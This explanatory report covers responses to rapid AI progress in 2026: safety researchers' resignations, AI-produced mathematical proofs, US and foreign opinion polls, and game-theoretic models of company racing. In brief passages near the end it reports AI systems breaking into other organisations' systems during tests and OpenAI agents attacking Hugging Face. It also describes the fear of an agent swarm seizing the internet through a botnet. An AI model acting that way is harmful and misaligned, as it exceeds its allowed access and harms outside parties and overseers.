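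Coxon had moved to Anthropic earlier in the year because of its reputation for safety. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, reports that he found its safety work sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly develop AI beyond human level without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

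He also said that many of his colleagues now speak of "crunchtime" and "endgame". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but at least one senior colleague said much the same in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

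Hubinger and Coxon held similar beliefs about the danger, but Coxon left his job and Hubinger stayed. Coxon thought that taking part made the race worse. People who stay often argue that if they stopped, a less careful competitor would take the lead.

Coxon is one of the first people known to have left Anthropic over AI safety, though several have left OpenAI and other companies for similar reasons. Earlier in 2026 another Anthropic safety researcher left to pursue poetry, warning that the world was in peril. The press covers such departures but rarely covers decisions to stay, so its reports are a poor guide to how many researchers are leaving.

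### Mathematicians and programmers

AI has already overtaken mathematicians on problems they had worked on for decades, so they have less need to imagine a threshold. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in January 2026 that the models were at about the level of contest problems. Alberto notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this view was out of date by May. In August Litt conceded a major bet about what AI could do in mathematics. He thought the models still could not do certain kinds of high-quality research, but expected them to soon.

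Fields Medalist Terence Tao had to revise his expectations even faster. In October, he suggested that people and AI together would not prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2050, according to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved it the following month.

A computer has checked the 17-million-line proof, but no person yet understands it. Tao acknowledged the progress but said mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it. He compared the method to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits but leaves the landscape barren. In *Millennium Pastimes*, Alberto summarises Tao's broader view as the belief that struggling with a problem changes the mathematician. Alberto adds that experts would rather develop one proof themselves than study ten finished ones, because they would gain more insight.

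Tao's complaint does not depend on any weakness in AI, because a stronger model would leave mathematicians even fewer problems to struggle with. If that model explained its proofs well, though, mathematicians could regain some of the understanding they lost.

After OpenAI announced in August that its Astra model had solved ten major problems, Kirwin Hampshire described a "profound spiritual crisis". He asked whether authors would keep writing if the Library of Babel, a fictional library containing every possible book, existed. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student, urged mathematicians to avoid working with AI companies and to defend the way they do research now. In *The end of the age of heroes*, Noah Smith thinks such a boycott is very unlikely and would fail anyway.

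Some mathematicians had organised before the largest results arrived. In June they released the Leiden Declaration on threats AI poses to the culture of mathematics. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze wrote in an endorsement that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding, and that he thinks about his own ideas without AI (quoted in Peter Woit, *End of Civilization News*, 2026).

Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, was less certain what would remain for people to do. In September OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. In Mint's *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, Gowers said he did not want to say it was all over for human mathematicians, but he certainly did not want to say the opposite. The month before, OpenAI had hosted mathematicians to discuss teaching, publication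 and the training of young researchers on the assumption that AI would become superhuman at mathematics, but they left without solutions.

When OpenAI released more than 300 results in October, one of its employees, who writes as roon, urged people to study them rather than become the "audience at a magic show". Alberto, in *Audience at a Magic Show*, doubts that this is possible. Chess players have learned a lot from computers but still cannot compete with them or always understand their moves.

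The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose post about the October results was called "The Mathocalypse", wrote in late November that the past week felt how he had always imagined the start of a singularity. He hoped it would affect only hard mathematical problems. Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH\*T* (2026) quotes his example of how quickly people adjust. A researcher had used AI to help prove that two-message quantum interactive proofs are as powerful as longer ones. In 2025 this would have been one of the year's top results in its field, but Aaronson now had to remind himself that it had happened.

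These accounts come from people who chose to write or speak publicly, and Alberto reports that other mathematicians feel the opposite of grief. Some evidence about programmers comes from their behaviour. In METR's second trial, some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and many others held back tasks. They clearly value the tools, but they may still miss writing code by hand.

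### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) offers the most systematic evidence. It draws on 40- to 60-minute interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 people: seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits.

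Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it. Six raised the loss of jobs or human relevance. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

The staff at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path from today's tools to automated research. The academics were more divided, and several thought automated research would require a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even people cannot recognise such ideas in advance.

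The two groups also described different working cultures. Frontier researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of failed promises about AI. One said that bringing up the idea of an intelligence explosion there could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

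The sample is too small and unusual to establish how common these views are. Field and colleagues found some participants through papers on recursive self-improvement and others through personal connections. They invited 182 people, and the 25 who accepted may care more about the subject than the rest. Because the views of the other 157 are unknown, the share of all those invited who see automated research as a top risk could be anywhere from 11% to 97%.

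The difference between academics and frontier staff rests on even fewer people, because only six frontier researchers and seven academics gave clear answers about the path to automation. If four of these 13 people had seen major obstacles and affiliation made no difference, all four would be academics in about one in 20 such samples. Claude sorted the answers into categories, and the study did not measure how often two people would have sorted them the same way.

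The interviews also took place before most of the events described here, so they cannot show whether academics became less sceptical after the proofs of 2026. They did not measure wellbeing or track career choices.

### Inside knowledge, social pressure and money

People close to the work sometimes know important things first. In November, Aaronson wrote that, according to multiple reliable sources, AI companies were holding back major discoveries in cryptography. He had not seen the details. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses.

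Anthropic's staff also judged their own pace more accurately than many outsiders did. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the factor at 1.5 or more.

Yet researchers' strong feelings do not closely follow the measured pace of progress. OpenAI's leading researchers signed the same letter as Anthropic's, although OpenAI's pace had barely increased on its own index. The OpenAI researchers may have been reacting to abilities the index does not measure, or to what their colleagues and rivals were saying.

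Field and colleagues found signs of both influences. One former frontier researcher said that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress turn out false. Others pointed out that strong believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, so the staff would be more convinced than academics even if they learned nothing from the work. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did. Some academics feel the opposite pressure, because they fear losing funding or respect if they take an intelligence explosion seriously.

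The November warnings are not independent. Cotra based hers on METR's report and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Their group published four days later and named the same report as its biggest single influence. Christiano, who is married to Cotra, also cited it, but gave weight to the advances in mathematics too. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, then took Christiano's interview as a further reason to think transformative events could be months away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

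Such ties affect how much each new warning should count, though they don't make the warnings wrong. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear if an intelligence explosion is near as if it is not. Four independent pieces would multiply the odds that one is near by 81, but four warnings based on the same piece would only triple them.

Money may distort public statements too. In June Woit asked why obscure mathematical results were suddenly getting so much publicity, and pointed to the upcoming stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hundreds of billions of dollars depended on which company seemed to have the better technology, and both were offering prominent mathematicians very large salaries. These incentives may explain why the companies promote their proofs, but a false proof would still fail a machine check.

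Calls to slow down are harder to explain by financial interest, though warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. According to Alberto, some readers dismissed Amodei's September call for pacing as marketing before Anthropic's listing.

Forecasts can be wrong for reasons other than hype or group pressure. Naam, one of the sharpest critics of early-threshold predictions, considers METR and the AI 2027 forecasters honest and competent, and says many of their predictions have been "stunningly accurate". He thinks they went wrong mainly because they lacked data from real work.

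The best evidence that the sense of an approaching threshold is more than group pressure comes from sceptics who changed their minds. Litt lost a bet because he was too doubtful, and Tao's estimate for the Riemann hypothesis failed within weeks. Both were persuaded by visible results, not by an AI company's culture. But those results showed AI's ability in mathematics, not whether AI will speed up its own development. Insiders have a smaller advantage on that question because, although they can try unreleased models, they have never seen an intelligence explosion either.

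## How the public reacts

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Most already wanted to slow it down in 2023, when the best models could handle only tasks that take people a few minutes.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

In February 2026 Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly". The table also includes three other polls. The Fox News poll in *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters about the use of AI, not its development. YouGov (2026) asked about AI's advance, as Pew did. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation, asked about AI's development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too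 fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The first column hardly changes, although Claude Mythos Preview, the break-in at Hugging Face and the AI employees' open letter all came between the first poll and the last. A similar YouGov question in early May got 71%, six points higher than YouGov's next result three weeks later. That difference is bigger than any in the table.

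Wording matters more when pollsters ask what should happen next. In a 2023 YouGov poll for a think tank, 72% of 1,001 Americans wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options in September. It found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in 2,051 interviews that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Quinnipiac's "stop" option was much milder because it implied that development would resume.

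Other pollsters made people choose between two answers. In May 2025, 77% preferred that companies get AI right even if progress is slower, while 23% preferred speed despite mistakes (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025)). Few people will defend mistakes, so that wording favours caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* offered a stronger reason for speed, staying ahead of countries like China, and still found 8 in 10 voters for a careful approach in December 2025. A careful approach need not be slow, though, and most people in the CBS poll also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard if it alone slowed down.

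### Concern and excitement since 2021

Pew Research Center has the longest comparable record. It asks whether the "increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, according to its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

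Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) uses a different question, whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Pew Research Center's age figures come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew) | Same, ages 18–29 | More harm than good (Gallup) | Same, ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
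| 2021 | 37% | 31% | | |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | | |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | | 27% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 31% | 36% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 39% | 47% |

The share of concerned Americans in Pew's surveys rose sharply between December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the following summer. It has not changed since then, while the time horizon METR measures has grown roughly 240-fold. Pew doesn't ask how strong the concern is, so people may have grown more worried without changing their answer.

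Although the total stayed flat, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's figures dip in 2025 and then return almost to where they began. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) shows a similar temporary shift in whether voters thought AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America. Voters were evenly split in June 2023, leaned towards "good" by 48% to 28% in July 2025, and were evenly split again that December. On these two measures, Americans had been warming to AI until the trend reversed in the second half of 2025 or early 2026.

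### How much the question matters

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random. All five found more negative views than positive, but the size of the gap varied widely. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, 34% said good and 55% said harm. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offer a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive one.

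Optimists seem especially likely to choose a middle answer. Among people who took a side, 38% were positive in Quinnipiac's poll, which had no middle answer, compared with 19% in Gallup's and 15% in Pew's, which did. Someone who mildly likes AI can say "both equally" when that option is available. The questions also differ in other ways, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

Poll results differ most on questions about extinction. In September Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. But in the YouGov poll only 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. A person who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably be very concerned and still reject YouGov's statement. YouGov's conclusion that most Americans don't see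 AI as an existential threat therefore goes too far, as would concluding from Quinnipiac's result that 73% expect extinction.

People also expect AI to be better for them personally than for society. In Pew's February survey, 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% expected a positive one. For the effect on themselves, 31% expected a negative one and 23% a positive one. YouGov finds the same gap on many subjects unrelated to AI.

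### Age, use and country

Polls differ on how views of AI's pace vary with age. AP-NORC found that 70% of people under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). The Fox poll in January found the reverse.

Some of the disagreement between polls may come from how pollsters recruit young people. In YouGov's poll, 32% of adults under 30 supported building data centres in their communities and 50% opposed it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found 8% in support and 70% opposed in the same age group. Annenberg offered a neutral answer, which should have lowered both figures, yet it found more opposition. Annenberg recruits people at random, while anyone can join YouGov's panel. Roser leaves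 out such opt-in polls and cites an extreme example in which one found that 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, while the figure in Pew's randomly recruited panel was 3%.

Annenberg's results also differ sharply by how much people use AI. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country and 9% a positive one. Among heavy users, 29% expected a negative effect and 29% a positive one. Using AI may make people view it more favorably, or people who already like it may use it more. The two groups barely differed on jobs, though, where 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative effect.

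Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, 2026). Of 1,002 Bulgarians interviewed face to face in October 2026, 32% expected more risks than benefits, 23% expected more benefits, and 32% expected about equal amounts (Vesti.bg, *Всеки трети българин ползва изкуствен интелект*, 2026). Among Bulgarians who took a side, 58% were negative, compared with 85% of Americans who took a side on Pew's question.

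In November, 1,800 adults in Russia answered an online poll on whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified. Figures in Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) add up to 59% who thought they were. Agreement rose steadily with age, from 49% of people under 30 to 68% of those over 60, so the recent American pattern of worried young people is not universal.

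### A viral essay and a famous chart

Many people first encountered the idea of exponential AI progress through Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant. On 10 February 2026 he published a 5,000-word essay on X, "Something Big Is Happening". *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* describes it as an overdue honest conversation with friends and family that compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid-19 changed everyone's lives. Schrittwieser had made a similar comparison five months earlier to a far smaller audience. Within two days Shumer's essay had 73 million views on X, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), though X's figures aren't always reliable and a view doesn't mean someone read the essay.

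Shumer's essay drew heavily on his own experience. "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," he wrote. In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype" and complained that it offered no data on reliability. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) accepted that AI completes long tasks at record speed but found the essay's tone and conclusions irresponsible.

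The critics' stronger objection is that Shumer generalizes from his own job to all others. Code is much easier to check than a contract, so his experience is a poor guide to how soon law firms will see the same change.

Journalists and investors became fascinated with METR's chart in spring 2026 because it reduces a technical field to one rising line, measured in hours of human work. The chart is also easy to misread, because a 16-hour time horizon sounds like two days of reliable work.

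The excitement doesn't seem to have spread very far. Annenberg asked mostly the same people in February–March and again in June–July how much they had heard about AI. The share answering "a great deal" fell from 27% to 23%.

### What people do

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them distrust it. The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues at Pew, though the question changed slightly. About a quarter use them every day. In a poll from the same month, YouGov (2026), 63% had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all, so at least 21% had used AI and distrusted it.

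Someone can find a chatbot useful at work and still expect AI to be bad for the country, and one person giving it up would not slow AI down. Three in ten adults told Pew that chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Use may not keep rising, though. In Annenberg's two surveys, the share of respondents who used AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, perhaps because of the summer holidays.

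Opposition is more visible where companies want to build AI data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed having one in their community, and the most common reasons were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026).

Data centres then became an issue in the November midterm elections. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. But the publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well, but Democrats won the election by wide margins for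 many reasons.

Voting on AI is hard partly because voters don't know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### What the concern is about

Polls indicate that people oppose data centres for reasons other than fear of AI. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Heavy users of AI were far less pessimistic than non-users about its effects but opposed data centres nearly as often (60% against 64%). The most likely reason for the opposition is electricity bills.

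Distrust of AI companies is widespread. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% had little or no trust in their leaders, and in a May poll by CBS News (2026) 78% thought the companies were trying to give themselves more power. This distrust could help to explain why so many people are worried, but not why the young have become more worried. Pew found that 59% lacked confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly in both 2024 and 2026. Between those years Democrats became less confident and Republicans more confident, which suggests that people's answers partly reflect who is in the White House.

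Fear of job losses may better explain pessimism about AI. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose 13 points. CBS found that people who expect job losses are more pessimistic about AI in other ways, while age and party matter less. But people who are pessimistic in general may also be more likely to expect job losses.

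Worry about one's own job does not fit the age pattern well. In Annenberg's early 2026 survey, about a third of workers under 30 worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with almost half of workers aged 30 to 49. Yet the younger group was more negative about AI's effect on the country. The question may have missed the main worry of people starting out, which is that nobody will hire them.

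Few polls make people choose between present harms and losing control of AI. Annenberg's respondents were most negative about privacy (69%), children's safety online (61%) and jobs (58%), but loss of control was not on its list. In the Bulgarian poll, which did include it, 44% named job losses among their greatest fears, 24% false information, and 15% the loss of human control over important decisions. Quinnipiac's respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%).

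Of the possible explanations for the public's reaction, fear of a threshold is the least tested in polls. The little evidence available is against this explanation, because many people who want AI slowed are not especially impressed by it. In YouGov's poll, 43% thought AI reasons worse than humans and 17% thought it reasons better. Adults under 45 rated AI more highly than older people did, yet were more willing to accept its present pace. That could change if exponential growth bias now keeps people from seeing how capable AI may soon be. None of these pollsters asked whether or when people expect AI to start improving itself, so nobody knows how many of the 73% who worry about human survival are thinking of a steep rise in AI's abilities.

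## How rival companies and governments respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the AI industry to slow the growth of its models' capabilities, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him within days. Their companies kept building stronger models. The leaders may still have been sincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down but lose by slowing down alone.

### Why a company that fears the pace may speed up

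Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. If both go slowly, they split the market and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If both race, they still split it, but the risk is 40%. If only one races, it takes 80 and the risk is 25%. Multiplying each share by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives these payoffs, with company A's first:

| | B goes slowly | B races |
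|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 45, 45 | 15, 60 |
| A races | 60, 15 | 30, 30 |

Each company gets 45 if both go slowly and 30 if both race, so both prefer the first outcome. But A gets more by racing whatever B does. If B goes slowly, A gets 60 by racing instead of 45, and if B races, A gets 30 instead of 15. B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification gives each company a chance to notice that the other has secretly sped up, and to respond in time. If B notices and responds, A gets 30 instead of 60. If B notices with probability q, cheating is worth 60 − 30q to A on average, which is less than the 45 from slowing together once q is above one half. Monitoring that good is worth at most 15 to each company, the difference between slowing together and racing together, so they race if it costs more. Even if monitoring costs little, two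 companies that are already racing can keep racing, since neither gains by slowing alone.

Whether companies face this dilemma also depends on how risky racing is. If a single racing company made the risk 50%, racing against a slow rival would be worth only 40, and two slow companies would have no reason to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game where two firms can change speed at any time and disaster is possible whenever the better model is ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Companies that disagree about the danger may therefore also disagree about whether restraint is possible.

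Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), object to treating the rival's choice as fixed, because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If B simply copies A, A is choosing between 45 and 30 and should slow down.

An experiment with 338 people supports the idea that players react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired players chose in each round between a safe step and an unsafe one, which was 50% longer and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices. Players who saw their opponent choose the unsafe step had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing it themselves. Falling behind also seemed to encourage risk, though that result was statistically weaker. The evidence is only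 suggestive, because the researchers looked for these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, and because no player's choice put the other in danger.

### When knowing a rival's position raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

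If nobody knows any team's capability, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of causing a disaster. The gain and loss balance when the safety level s equals µ ÷ (en), and teams choose full safety if that value is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. Adding a third team lowers s to two thirds and raises the risk to one in three.

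The two-team race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities. A leading team that knows the runner-up's capability sets its safety level, s, at its lead divided by e, up to full safety. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, s is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%.

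Knowing a rival's position is therefore most dangerous when the rival is close and the teams badly want to beat each other. With less enmity, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. If e and µ are both 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Having no information is safest in each case, but that isn't possible for companies that publish benchmark scores and sell their models.

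Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas in the 2013 race model, information about rivals can make teams less careful. The models differ in timing. In the 2013 model, each team acts once, so news that a rival is close can only tempt it to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch and respond to each other, so if new capabilities stay hidden for a while, a cheater can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. A company that publishes its progress shows rivals whether it is ahead, which can intensify a race, and whether it is keeping an agreement, which can help sustain it.

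### How much the prize for speed matters

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how far competition could push companies beyond the pace they would choose together. The model follows three companies from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months, safety knowledge accumulates, and a catastrophe at one company destroys the value of all three.

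Each company tries to maximise

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

Here e^(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens, T is the number of months the company takes, and r is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. B is what a surviving company is worth even without commercial leadership, Π is the extra prize for leadership, and p is the chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5.

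Delay gives safety research more time. Let V be the amount of hazard that one more month of delay removes. Under a rule that binds all three companies, delay is worthwhile as long as V is above r, or 0.25% a month. A company choosing for itself stops slowing down much sooner, when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = (3 × 0.25%) + (7.5% × 2 × 0.5) = 8.25%

N is the number of companies and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is Nr instead of r because the company ignores the harm its speed does to the other two. The second term is the value of taking the prize from them.

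| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Duration | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company adopts the common limit alone | 0.06%, and 35% at its rivals | | 57% |
| Common limit, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

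The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. If the risk of racing is 25% instead, the common limit reduces it to about 4%. Gan also chose κ to make the companies spend half their computing power on research, so the model is not evidence that they would. In the model, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses are not enough to explain such a race without a large reward for speed.

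Surprisingly, in the same model, if every company made its findings open source immediately, nobody could get ahead and all three would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep their best ideas private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

### Alarms, secrecy and conditional promises

Companies have reacted sharply to each other's releases. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google moved staff onto AI products and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own and postponed advertising and other projects to improve ChatGPT. In both cases a rival's release quickly changed a company's priorities, but neither case shows that a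 company dropped a safety test.

Secrecy is another natural response. Anthropic redacted METR's report partly to stop competitors from copying its methods. Companies have also been slow to reveal failures. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May. Google disclosed this in September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages such secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

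Some safety promises now depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

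Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with its models. The February 2026 revision dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In June the company offered to stop, but only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026).

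A conditional promise can support cooperation, as when two companies each slow down because the other does. It can also let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. The outcome depends on whether a company offers to match a rival's restraint, as Anthropic does, or only reserves the right to respond to a rival's recklessness, as OpenAI does in its clause.

### The case for racing

President Trump presents AI as a contest with China that has one winner. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said at a White House ceremony in September, adding that there would probably be no second place (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). When the companies' leaders urged a slowdown, he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). His administration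 had already rejected global governance of AI and promoted national "AI sovereignty" at a February summit in India (White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)).

The best argument for racing holds even if the danger is real. If powerful AI brings decisive military and economic strength, and China will not slow down, then American restraint changes who gets it first without making anyone safer. Amodei shares part of the fear behind this argument and insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

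Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies compete to buy, made a commercial argument for safety at the same ceremony, saying "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Customers do punish unreliable products, but in the two-company game each company races even though it already expects to lose everything in a catastrophe.

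A country that races ahead in AI can also help the rival it is trying to beat. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, so the follower speeds up when the leader does. The 81% comes from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured the real figure.

Other opponents of a slowdown doubt the warnings themselves. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and that no disaster followed when others built better ones. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it has little bearing on today's models, which in 2026 broke into other organisations' systems during work or tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

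### The case for pacing

Amodei wants to slow the growth of capabilities without stopping training or research. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it helps build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical collective. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

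Amodei proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to reveal how dangerous ones would behave, but that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk.

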